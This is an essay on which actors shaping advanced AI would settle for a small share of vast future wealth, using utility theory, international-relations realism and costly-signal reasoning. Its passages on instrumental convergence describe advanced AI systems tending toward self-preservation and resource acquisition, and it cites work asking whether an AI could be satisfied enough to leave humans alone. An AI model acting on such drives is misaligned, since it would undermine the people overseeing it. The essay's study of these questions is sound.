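# Which actors shaping advanced AI would be content with a small share of vast wealth, and which would always want more

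## What it means for an actor to be satiable

Advanced AI may one day multiply the world's wealth many times over. People, companies and governments would then have to choose between settling for a modest share and competing for more, and their choice would depend partly on what they want. An actor is *satiable*, or resource-satiable, if a small share of future resources would give it nearly all the value it would get from owning everything. It is *resource-hungry* if a small share would leave much of that value out of reach, because it could keep using more resources to further its aims. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life among friends is plausibly satiable. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist is resource-hungry, even if that wish is admirable.

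In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) apply the term "resource-satiable" to values rather than to the actors who hold them. They ask what good policy would look like if machines far surpassed human intelligence and economic growth sped up by orders of magnitude. In such a world, they argue, a small fraction of output would achieve nearly everything that resources can achieve for many values.

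Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a guaranteed income funded by 5% of world output. In 2017, that share would have paid each person about $530 a year. Paying 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year each would take about $304 trillion, so world output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on whether one counts at purchasing power or at market exchange rates, or about six doublings. World output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. But Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence.

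They drew a principle from cases like this, which they called *epsilon-magnanimity* after the mathematician's letter for an arbitrarily small quantity. The principle is that in a very rich world, the thing to avoid is generosity of exactly zero. Whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid or nothing hardly matters, since neither would change much. But if a state is so rich that 0.1% would give everyone on Earth an excellent life, the step from zero to 0.1% matters enormously, and the step from 0.1% to 10% may matter little. Similarly, a planner who cares only slightly about animals will tolerate factory farming while society is poor and discourage it once society is rich enough, but a planner who cares nothing for animals never will.

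The principle of epsilon-magnanimity applies to values that have a little support, meet no direct opposition, and lose out to stronger values only because resources are short. A wish to see everybody fed qualifies, but a wish to see one's own creed prevail does not, because other people would object to it at any level of wealth. Epsilon-magnanimity is also a trait of the actor who gives, whereas satiability is a trait of the actor who has to be content with a small share. A resource-hungry actor could be epsilon-magnanimous and still keep 99.9% for its own purposes, while a satiable actor could be thoroughly selfish but have no use for more than a small share.

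### The motive to take more than one's share

Economists represent how much a share is worth to an actor with a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome so that the numbers represent the actor's choices, including its choices between gambles. If an actor is indifferent between getting some outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then the utility of the certain outcome is 70% of the way from that of the worst outcome to that of the best. *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses this method to value whole futures. Utility is *linear* if it is proportional to resources, so that twice as much is twice as good. With *diminishing marginal utility*, each further unit of resources adds less utility than the one before.

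In the conference talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler (2018) used diminishing marginal utility to argue that abundance could make rivalry much less intense. He assumed logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of an actor's resources is worth the same. His example starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock, so that whatever one gains the other loses. If the stock grows by half and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up far worse off than before. If the stock grows a thousandfold, the remaining 10% still leaves the other party far better off than when it started.

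If two parties each start with half a unit of wealth and the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split multiplies each holding by 1,000, a gain of 6.9 on a natural logarithmic scale. Taking 90% of the new total would bring a gain of 7.5, so the equal share provides 92% of that gain. If a failed attempt to take 90% would leave the party where it began, the attempt is worth making only when the chance of failure is below about 8%. After an expansion of 50%, it is worth making at any chance of failure up to 59%. Drexler concluded that once a party allows for the conflict it would provoke, trying to grab everything has a negative expected payoff, and that its best course is to aim for a division the others would find reasonably fair.

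Valuing wealth logarithmically does not by itself make an actor care less about a larger share as the total grows. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 50% to 90% is worth 0.59 whatever the size of the total, so expansion only raises what the greedy party stands to lose. In a later essay under the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler admits the difficulty in a footnote: a logarithmic function values a doubling from $100 million as highly as a doubling from $100,000, although most people who have $100,000 would care far more about the second. He therefore asks decision-makers to view the whole expansion from their starting point, as a single step. This is a lot to ask, because even very fast growth tends to come in stages, and an actor that got used to each stage would find the next doubling as tempting as the last.

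Drexler acknowledges that his model covers only resources. It leaves out *positional goods*, whose value depends on having more or better ones than other people, so expansion does not create more top positions. He replies that abundance softens this problem because everyone can have a high standard of living even when wealth is very unequal. In the 2018 talk, billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest have only orbital spacecraft. This may satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but not those who want a higher one. He grants that power over other people remains a problem.

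A state may also want more for the sake of security, only because a rival has more and could use it as a threat. Scholars of international relations distinguish a *security-seeking state*, which expands only when it believes its safety requires it, from a *greedy state*, which would expand even if it were perfectly safe. A thousandfold expansion in resources does not by itself make a security-seeking state safe, and may alarm it if its rival's forces grow too. Drexler believes that purely defensive systems could make unequal holdings safe for everyone, but he leaves most of the argument to further work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly says that states would do better to cooperate where cooperation leads to abundance, but that by default one might expect the United States and China to compete for a greater share, perhaps by sabotage.

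*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting investors all over the world buy into AI companies. Bostrom observed that a person with either 1,000 galaxies or 10 solar systems could meet most of their non-positional personal requirements many times over. If an owner of 1,000 galaxies gave 0.1% to the existing human population, each person would get around ten solar systems. He contrasted these satiable wants with positional preferences, which many actors have and which no quantity of resources satisfies. He added that even if a tiny stake would satisfy an actor's long-term wants, the actor may not find that prospect "realistic" enough to be a comfort beforehand, and may make desperate moves to enlarge its share. Satiable actors can therefore behave greedily if they do not expect the abundance, or do not expect to be given any of it.

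### Diminishing, bounded, satiated

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) proposes that human values are satiable, because people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had similarly remarked that most people would rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten. Both claims are probably true, but they don't establish satiability. In each case the two options give the same average amount, so an actor with linear utility is indifferent, and one whose marginal utility diminishes even slightly takes the sure thing. If anything supports satiability, it is the strength of the preference, the "much" in "much rather", which a single choice cannot measure.

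Three different properties are often described in similar terms. The weakest is diminishing marginal utility, where each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. *Bounded utility* is stronger, because utility never rises above some ceiling, however many resources the actor gains. Logarithmic utility has the first property but not the second, since it keeps flattening without ever reaching a ceiling. Satiation at a definite amount is stronger still, because further units beyond that amount add nothing. An actor with bounded utility may never reach such a point, since its utility can keep rising towards the ceiling by ever smaller amounts. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses oxygen as an example of satiation. A diver whose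 equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air do not stockpile canisters of it.

One number describes how fast marginal utility falls. *Relative risk aversion*, as *Why wait?* (2026) defines it, is the percentage decrease in marginal utility for each percentage increase in resources. If this number, written η, is the same at every level of wealth, then the utility of y units is

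u(y) = y^(1−η) / (1−η),

with the logarithm of y taking the formula's place when η is 1. At η = 0 utility is linear. At η = 1, doubling an actor's wealth halves the value of its next unit, and at η = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. For any η above 1 the function has a ceiling: with η = 2, for instance, utility is −1/y, which climbs towards zero and never gets there.

Take an actor that now holds 1 unit. The future total will be 1,000,000 units, and somebody offers the actor 1% of it, which is 10,000 units. Utility scales have no natural zero, so the sensible measure is the gain from accepting the offer divided by the gain from taking everything, both counted from the present holding:

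[u(10,000) − u(1)] / [u(1,000,000) − u(1)].

| Relative risk aversion | Utility of y units | Value of the 1% share, as a fraction of the gain from taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | y | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2√y | 9.9% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | ln y | 67% |
| 1.5 | −2/√y | 99.1% |
| 2 | −1/y | 99.99% |

All but the first of these actors have diminishing marginal utility, meaning that they value each further unit less than the one before, but only the last two are satiable. With a 1% share, the actor with a relative risk aversion of 0.5 still has nine tenths of the possible gain in utility left to gain. An actor with logarithmic utility, which Drexler used as his illustration, has a third left.

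The last column also shows the chance of success above which an actor should give up the sure 1% to try for everything, assuming failure would leave it with its 1 unit. The linear actor would gamble at any chance above 1 in 100. The logarithmic actor would need a chance above two in three, and the actor with a relative risk aversion of 2 would need the risk of failure to be below about 1 in 10,000.

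These differences make bargains possible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses deals that could be struck before anyone knows who will come out ahead, such as risk-tolerant people insuring risk-averse ones, or the United States and China agreeing to share some future resources. Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of ending up with the whole million units, while the loser stays at 1. A rival with a relative risk aversion of 2 would trade its half-chance for a guaranteed 1%, and a rival with linear utility would accept the other 99%. Two rivals with linear utility would gain nothing from such a trade, because each values a certain half the same as an even chance of the whole. Only the costs and dangers of the contest would give them a reason to settle.

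An actor can look cautious in small gambles even if its marginal utility diminishes very slowly. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, describes a system that prefers $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing. An actor with no other resources and a relative risk aversion of just 0.25 would make that choice. The same actor would get about 3% of the possible gain in utility from 1% of the million units.

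A ceiling on utility doesn't guarantee that an actor will be content with a small share, because the ceiling may be too far off to matter. *Constant absolute risk aversion*, the form of utility that *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) adopts for AI systems, is bounded above. Its formula is 1 − e^(−y/k), where k sets how many units it takes to get near the top. If k is 100 units, the 1% share gives the actor practically all the utility it would get from having everything. If k is a billion units, the share gives it only about 1% of that utility, because the curve is almost straight over the first million units. Forethought makes the same observation about moral aims. A person might hold that the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, but anything humanity does would be such a small part of the whole that this person would, in practice, value resources linearly. Someone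 with linear moral aims would rate an ideal civilisation spread across the Milky Way at one 20-billionth of the best feasible outcome, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

The size of the total and the actor's starting point also matter. With logarithmic utility and a present holding of 1 unit, a 1% share gives a third of the possible gain when the total is 1,000 units, two thirds when it is a million, and five sixths when it is a trillion. The total would have to be 10^20 times the present holding for a 1% share to give 90%. An actor that already holds 1,000 units gets less from 1% of a million, a third of the possible gain with logarithmic utility and 90% with a relative risk aversion of 2. So a great power or a billionaire may be harder to content than a pensioner with the same utility function.

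Most actors have several aims. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that one unlimited aim among many limited ones makes the whole set unlimited, a point it makes mainly about AI systems but illustrates with people. Such an actor would indeed always prefer more, but this implies little about how much it would risk to get it. Suppose that 99% of the value an actor could get from owning everything comes from aims that a 1% share would meet in full, and the remaining 1% comes from an aim that grows linearly. The 1% share then gives the actor just over 99% of the total value. It would take more resources if it gave up nothing to get them, but it would not fight a dangerous war for them. A stronger reason to doubt easy optimism, which the same supplement also gives, is that an actor that can be fully satisfied may still need a whole galaxy to get there.

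### Organisations, and what counts as evidence

A utility function can represent an actor's choices only if they are consistent, and an organisation's choices often are not. Three directors who decide by majority vote can prefer expansion to dividends, dividends to research, and research to expansion. No assignment of numbers to the three options can represent that cycle. A company also does not want things in the way a person does. It is therefore more useful to ask how the rules and leaders of a company, agency or state would make it behave as its resources grow, and in particular whether it would stop at a small share when it could try for more.

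An organization can be more or less satiable than the people inside it. Bostrom, in the 2025 paper, assumes that the profit motive would drive much of what an AI company does. He expects shareholders' other interests to count for more than usual, since the company's products could transform their own lives. He also notes that a public benefit corporation, whose charter sets a public purpose beside profit, has more room to give profit up. Such a charter could also restrain a founder who always wants more. Where several companies compete, however, if one holds back, another may just take the business, so a firm full of easily contented people could still act as if it always wanted more.

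Nobody has ever had to choose between 1% and all of a millionfold expansion in wealth, so the evidence on how actors would choose is indirect. Theory can show what behaviour a given preference would lead to, and where different preferences would lead to the same behaviour. The most troublesome overlap is between *terminal goals*, which an actor pursues for their own sake, and *instrumental goals*, which it pursues only because they help it reach something else. An actor with modest terminal goals may still accumulate resources as a means of achieving them. Surveys ask people directly what they want, but the answers depend on what people are willing to say and able to imagine. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, such as whether other people get more, but the stakes are usually small.

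Surveys and experiments cover a narrow band of wealth, so extrapolating beyond it is risky. Forethought notes that many functions can fit the same few moral intuitions yet give very different values outside the range those intuitions cover. The same is true of measured attitudes to money.

Financial and budget records cover decisions closer to the scale that matters. They show what billionaires, agencies and governments did with real resources, but rarely why. Historical comparisons can cover decades of an actor's behavior, including how it changed after a victory or sudden wealth, but the cases are few and differ from one another. The charters, court filings and letters of AI companies and their founders are the most direct evidence about the actors who may have to make the choice. Many of these documents were written to persuade investors, judges or the public. A charter that caps what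 a company may take is better evidence the harder it is to amend.

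## Theory: telling a need for means from an unlimited goal

An actor with an unlimited goal can look the same from outside as one with a limited goal that it does not yet feel able to secure. A billionaire who reinvests every dollar may want ever more money, or may want a fixed amount and fear a crash. A state that doubles its army may want its neighbour's land, or may fear its neighbour's army. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observes that people usually accumulate far more than they need to stay alive, for comfort, status, friends and influence, and less often for altruistic or other expensive aims. The wish for comfort may be satisfied fairly soon and the wish for status may never be, but an observer cannot tell which of them a fortune serves from its size alone.

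### Why modest goals can call for large means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even without a greedy or hostile goal. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them.

Bostrom generalized the idea as the thesis of *instrumental convergence*. Some things raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever else they want. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. He pointed out that most adults file a tax return because trouble with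 the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, and nobody says they have a drive to do it.

Resources are on the list because an agent can turn them into many other things. Bostrom imagines an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to build computers that work out how best to run the planet, and defences to guard it. In a footnote he considers a goal that seems as limited as a goal can be, making 32 paperclips. Having made them, the agent could use more resources to check that there really were 32 and that each met the specification. Each further check would add less than the one before, but as long as the agent had nothing better to do, it would keep checking and acquiring more resources to do so.

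The example works only if the agent can get the extra resources without sacrificing or risking anything that matters to it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each check halves it. After ten checks the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and an eleventh check would reduce it by about 1 in 200,000. If getting the resources for that check carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing the paperclips, the agent should stop. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would take that risk, and far larger ones, for a chance to double its output. The two agents behave differently only when getting more resources requires a sacrifice or a risk, so how much an actor will give up or risk to get more is better evidence of its goal than how much it has acquired.

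Bostrom expects a superintelligent system without rivals to need very few resources to expand, because it could send out self-copying probes with little more than it took to build the first. He adds that expansion may not be worth the resources for agents that lack such technology or that compete with others of similar power. People, companies and states are all in one or both of those positions today. The thesis therefore implies that they have a reason to want more, but not that this reason will outweigh the effort and resources needed to get it.

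The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, doubts the thesis even for machines. He used decision theory to study an agent with randomly chosen desires, and concluded that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that help it acquire resources. One reply is that resources matter because they improve an agent's later position, so a model without actions that do this cannot test the thesis. The dispute matters less for human actors, because their desires are far from random. Nearly all of them want to go on existing, and wealth usually helps with that.

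### States that want only to be safe

A state that wants only to survive can appear to have unlimited ambitions. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts states with householders, who can bar their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe, which is the *security dilemma*. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended. When other states arm in reply, the first state has a real reason to arm further.

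A state may also seize land and raw materials because it fears losing access to them in wartime, which Jervis says partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. The state must then protect what it acquires. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

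The political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, goes furthest in this direction. His theory, offensive realism, has five assumptions: no authority stands above states, all states have some ability to attack, none can be certain of another's intentions, survival is each state's most important goal, and states are reasonably good at choosing strategies to survive. He concludes that every great power ultimately aims to maximise its share of world power, which in practice means dominating its own region and preventing any rival from dominating another. Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, explains that Mearsheimer allows no earlier stopping point because a state cannot know what margin of power over its neighbours would be safe today, let alone what its rivals will be capable of in a decade or two.

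Mearsheimer (2025) contrasts this concern for relative power with the outlook of economists, who mostly count absolute gains and so expect trade to leave everyone better off. He also defines survival broadly, as a state keeping its territory, population and resources and continuing to decide its own policy at home and abroad. The broader the definition, the more threats to survival there are and the more power a state needs to meet them. A broad definition also makes the theory harder to refute, since a state can present almost any expansion as protection for its independence.

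Mearsheimer describes how states with a modest terminal goal could act as if they were resource-hungry. He has not shown that their goals are modest, because a state whose goal was conquest would also seek as much power as it could get.

### Greedy states and costly limits

Other scholars believe the difference in motive shows up in behaviour. Randall Schweller, in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), objected that if every state wanted only security, and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear. He blamed greedy states, which want more than safety, for much of the trouble that realists attribute to anarchy. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* describes a middle position, defensive realism, in which states will stop well short of dominance where geography or technology favours the defender.

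Jervis gives reasons to think that such conditions exist. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could ignore minor upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to meddle in its neighbours' politics. Nuclear weapons later gave the superpowers protection similar to Britain's, because a state whose weapons can survive a first strike can deter an attack even if its rival keeps building more. In 1978 Jervis put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than 1% of national output, so the means needed for that purpose were limited and small. He added that states also have interests well beyond their own territory, which cost more to protect.

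Charles Glaser, another political scientist, summarised his theory in the magazine GW Research (2011). He argued that a state's best strategy depends on its motives, its material position, including how easy it is to defend, and what it knows about its rival's motives. Even a state that wants only security sometimes does best to compete, but in other conditions it does better to cooperate. It can also show that it is not greedy by reciprocating another state's restraint. Andrew Kydd argued similarly in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that security-seeking states can often recognise one another.

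A state can be greedy without being resource-hungry. A state that wants one lost province back, and would take it even if nobody threatened it, is greedy, but it would be content once it had the province. And if Mearsheimer is right, a security-seeking state may never be content. So we need to know both whether an actor wants resources as a means and whether anything short of everything would meet its need.

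Restraint is informative only if a greedy state would lose too much by showing it. Suppose a rival proposes a limit on weapons suited to attack, and accepting would bring either kind of state trade and lower tension worth 5 units. A security-seeking state loses 2 units by accepting, because it gives up weapons it hoped never to use. A greedy state loses 10, because it also gives up the conquests it hoped to make. Only the security-seeking state gains on balance, so acceptance is a *costly signal*, an act that reveals something about an actor because other kinds of actors would lose too much by doing it.

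Observers rarely know these costs exactly, so they have to work with probabilities. Let the rival start out 70% confident that the state is security-seeking. It thinks a security-seeking state would accept the limit with probability 80% and a greedy one with probability 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the estimate after acceptance:

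(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 90%.

If the state refuses, the estimate is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%.

Refusal changes the rival's estimate more than acceptance does, because the rival expected acceptance. The starting estimate also matters, since an observer who began only 20% confident would reach just 50% after the same acceptance. Glaser recounts that during the Cold War, American hawks saw the Soviet Union as highly ambitious, while doves thought insecurity largely drove it. Because they started so far apart, both camps could revise their views correctly after every treaty and still disagree.

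The inference weakens when a greedy state loses less by imitating a security-seeking one. If it can hide the forbidden weapons, or rebuild them within months, it may lose 3 units rather than 10 by accepting the limit, and it will sign too. Raising the reward to 12 units has the same effect, so a rival that rewards restraint more generously learns less from seeing it. The table keeps the 70% starting point and the 80% chance that a security-seeking state accepts, and varies only the greedy state's behaviour.

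| Chance that a greedy state accepts | Confidence that the state is security-seeking, after acceptance | The same, after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 33% |
| 20% | 90% | 37% |
| 50% | 79% | 48% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row the signal is worthless, because both kinds of state behave alike.

Real agreements are hard to place in such a table. In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Glaser gives the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as an example. The United States and the Soviet Union essentially gave up defences against each other's missiles, so a state that hoped to strike first and block the retaliation would have lost a great deal by signing. But the treaty also spared both sides an expensive arms race, and a greedy state would value that saving as much as any other state would.

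Mearsheimer objects instead that even if we read today's leaders correctly, we learn little about who will govern in five years. Suppose that over some period a security-seeking state has a 20% chance of turning greedy, and a greedy one never reforms. The 90% confidence that followed acceptance then falls to about 72%, almost back to where it started. The first test still has some value, but the chance of such a change is a good reason to keep testing a rival's motives and to keep some defences meanwhile.

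### Four tests for actors of every kind

The same reasoning applies to the ordinary conduct of people and companies, though few of them are ever offered an arms treaty. Their conduct is informative when an actor that only needs means would behave differently from one with an unlimited goal, and when pretending would require a real sacrifice. Four such situations appear in the records often enough to serve as tests.

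The *safety test* is whether an actor's demand for resources falls once its safety is assured. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, applied it in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack it successfully, and asked why it would want more weapons. The test was right in this case, but it can easily mislead, because actors respond to the danger they perceive, which outsiders tend to underrate. Jervis notes that states regularly fail to see how much they menace others. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty must have a guilty conscience. Likewise, a person who grew up poor may keep saving even when they have enough wealth to make anyone else feel secure. The opposite mistake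 is also possible, since demand may fall because an actor is exhausted or short of money, and rise again when it recovers.

A second approach, the *substitute test*, is to offer the actor what it says it needs in another way. Jervis remarks that if an international authority could guarantee access to foreign supplies, states would lose that motive for controlling the places that supply them. A state that refused such a guarantee and still wanted the territory would show that it wanted more than the supplies. The same test applies to a company founder who claims to need control only to keep a technology safe, if someone equally careful could hold control instead.

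An actor may refuse a substitute because it doubts the substitute is secure, and in politics it seldom is. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two went to war, and a Japanese planner could distrust that supply without being greedy. Refusal is therefore strong evidence of an unlimited goal only if the actor had good reason to believe the guarantee would hold. Acceptance can mislead too, because an ambitious actor may take what is offered now and seek the rest when it is stronger.

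How an actor uses its last unit of resources often reveals more than how it uses the average one. This *marginal-unit test* is the easiest of the four to apply to budgets. Fixed fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour, so a state that spends its last billion on them looks less expansionist than one that spends it on heavy mobile guns. But money spent on one purpose frees money for another. Hitler also built forts, which defended Germany in the west and helped it to threaten the east. Churchill reported that Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that once France could no longer enter German territory, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies.

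The marginal unit of private wealth is misleading in another way. A rich person who has met every ordinary want will spend the next million on whatever want is left, even a faint one. If that want is a cause with no upper limit, such as saving lives, the person will look resource-hungry, even though they might give up very little to do more of it. Reinvested money is even weaker evidence of an actor's goals, since saving is compatible with nearly all of them.

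The *control test* is whether people who give money away try to keep control over it. Someone who wanted wealth for comfort has no use for the surplus and should not much mind who directs it afterwards, while someone who wanted power may give away the money but keep the votes, the board seat or the right to choose the trustees. Such a donor gives up consumption but little influence. States can also keep influence over money they give away by attaching conditions to foreign aid.

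Yet a donor may keep control for good reasons. A careful donor may doubt that anybody else would spend the money well, or fear that a company's next owner would drop its public purpose. In that case control is an instrumental goal, and the natural next step is to apply the substitute test by considering whether the donor would hand control to an independent body bound to the same purpose. Formal documents can also understate a donor's control, because a donor who has resigned every office may still have the loyalty of all the current officeholders.

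### Means that become ends

All four tests show what an actor wants when tested, and what actors want changes over time. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people first desire money for what it will buy, and that some end up wanting to have it more than to use it. He thought the desire for power and fame could change in the same way. Someone may seek office to pass a particular law, then find, once it has passed, that they cannot bear to leave.

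According to Bostrom, an agent normally has reason to prevent such changes in its goals, since it is less likely to achieve its present goals if it stops having them. He admits that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. Sometimes they even choose the change. For example, people who decide to have a child may not care much for children at the time, but can expect to love their own child for its own sake. Few people choose to become misers this way. They are more likely to become misers through habit, or through years of judging their own success by a number.

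A means can become an organisation's goal without anyone's values changing. If a company sets out to cure a disease but promotes whoever raises revenue fastest, people who care about revenue will eventually run it. An army that recruits for one war may keep officers whose careers depend on another war. Such an organisation's founding purpose is then weak evidence of how it will behave, and its current leaders' conduct is better evidence.

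An actor can come to want a means for its own sake without wanting an unlimited amount of it. A mayor who has come to love being mayor, for example, may only want to stay in office. But the original purpose usually set a limit, such as enough money to retire on, and that limit disappears when a person starts to want money for itself. The change also affects the results of the safety and substitute tests, since neither reassurance nor a replacement will now satisfy the actor. Whether the actor would be content with a small share depends on whether it enjoys having the thing or getting more of it.

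People who foresee that they may come to want money or office for its own sake have a reason to bind themselves early, while it is still only a means. They can pledge to give away the surplus, accept a term limit or write a cap into a company's charter. Someone who never expects to want more than a modest amount loses little by such a promise, so refusing to make one is some evidence of wanting more. Making the promise is weaker evidence of modest wants when the fortune is still remote, because a person with no realistic prospect of a billion dollars gives up nothing by pledging it.

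## Theory: how great wealth changes a person with mixed desires

Once a person is rich enough to meet their ordinary wants, they can put each further dollar toward any want that has no limit. They can then begin to act as if they always wanted more, even though their wants haven't changed.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines the hope that abundance will make people generous. The argument is that once people have met their own needs, even those with only a weak desire to do good will spend nearly all their remaining wealth on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill partly agree. They expect most resources to go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, but they doubt that those preferences will always be altruistic.

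### One limited want and one unlimited want

*Convergence and Compromise* represents such a person with a utility function that flattens out for one kind of good and is linear for the other. A simple example is

u(c, x) = ln(c) + b·x,

where c is the person's lifetime spending on personal consumption, x is their spending on an unlimited aim, and b is the value of each dollar spent on that aim. Let b be one ten-millionth. Spending $10 million on the aim then adds one unit of utility, as much as multiplying personal consumption by about 2.7.

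The next dollar of consumption adds 1/c, which shrinks as consumption rises, while the next dollar for the aim always adds b. The two are equal when consumption reaches 1/b, or $10 million. A person with less than that spends everything on themselves, so nobody could tell from their spending that they had the aim. Every dollar beyond that point goes to the aim, which gets half of a $20 million fortune, 90% of $100 million, and 99.9% of $10 billion.

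The person's attitude to risk also changes at $10 million. Below that level their relative risk aversion is 1, as for anyone with logarithmic utility, and above it their relative risk aversion is zero. Suppose this person has $10 billion and can toss a coin that will either double the fortune or cut it to $10 million. Keeping the fortune is worth 1,015.1 units of utility, of which consumption provides only 16.1. The toss is worth 1,015.6 on average, so the person very slightly prefers to gamble. Someone with the same taste for consumption but no unlimited aim would refuse the toss, and would prefer any guaranteed sum above about $447 million to it.

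As the total grows, a 1% share becomes less satisfying to this person, though it becomes more satisfying to an actor with purely logarithmic utility. If this person now has $100,000, the share gives them 17% of the possible gain when the total is $100 million, 1.4% when it is $10 billion, and 1.0% when it is $1 trillion.

The result depends heavily on b. If b were 10,000 times smaller, consumption would rise until it reached $100 billion, and someone with $10 billion would spend nothing on the aim. The aim does not have to be linear for consumption's share of the fortune to shrink towards zero. This would also happen if the aim's value grew with the square root of the money spent on it, although consumption itself would then never stop rising.

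### Unlimited aims that help nobody else

Self-interest can be linear too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want ever more shrines to their own image, knowing that these benefit nobody. MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives the example of a person who collects galaxies like stamps. Some of these examples involve a desire for rank, such as wanting more galactic-scale art than a rival has.

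Nobody can buy a copy of themselves today, so we can learn little from current spending about the demand for one. Moorhouse and MacAskill still treat billionaires' modest giving as weak evidence that wealth alone will not make people generous. They expect new technology to create more ways to spend money on oneself, and they note that ideological aims can be as unlimited as selfish ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also roughly guess how common such aims will be. They suggest that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people whose preferences are approximately linear. If the altruists' own preferences are linear, this implies that about one person in ten would be resource-hungry. The figure rests on judgement, and they say it could rise because AI advisers might lead more people to linear views and wealth itself would bring out neglected linear wants.

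### Bargaining after the limited wants are met

Moorhouse and MacAskill think compromise between groups with different values is the most likely route to a very good future. Compromise works best when one side is easy to satisfy. In one of their examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible to exist. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. If members of the majority turned out to have linear aims as well, the Milky Way would not be enough for them.

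Rivals could still agree on a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that serves both sides' aims. A group that cares about bliss and a group that cares about wisdom might build a society that is both blissful and wise. But if each aim is best served by a very specific use of resources, a mixture may serve neither well. Similar aims can also make a deal harder. For example, two people who want to fill space with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

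Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that the gains from hybrid goods are limited. If two people each own a galaxy and find a hybrid that gives both of them 99.999% of what they could get from each galaxy, each ends up with only about twice as much value as before. A hundredfold gain would require a good nearly ideal by 100 different standards at once. Bargains in which a cautious rival settles for a small but certain share also become rarer, because in the model a person with more than $10 million no longer gives up anything for certainty.

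The timing of a bargain could therefore matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who bargain now might get most of what they want from goods whose value diminishes quickly, whereas people who are already very rich would be bargaining only over their linear wants. In the model above, this is true only of modest sums. To someone with $100,000, a guaranteed $10 million is worth more than half of the gain from $50 million, but only 0.2% of the gain from $20 billion. Someone who expected the $20 billion to be on offer would hold out for it even while poor. Early bargains are easier mainly if people have not yet noticed their unlimited aims, which is plausible, since few people today have a settled view on how much they would want at the scale of galaxies.

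### People in whom the aim never takes over

Some people may have no unlimited aim. *Convergence and Compromise* describes someone who thinks that if their friends and family live good lives, and the future is not abjectly bad, things are about as good as they can get. For this person b is zero, and extra wealth is useful only as insurance. The essay adds that most people's preferences today are probably too loosely ordered for any numerical scale of value to represent them.

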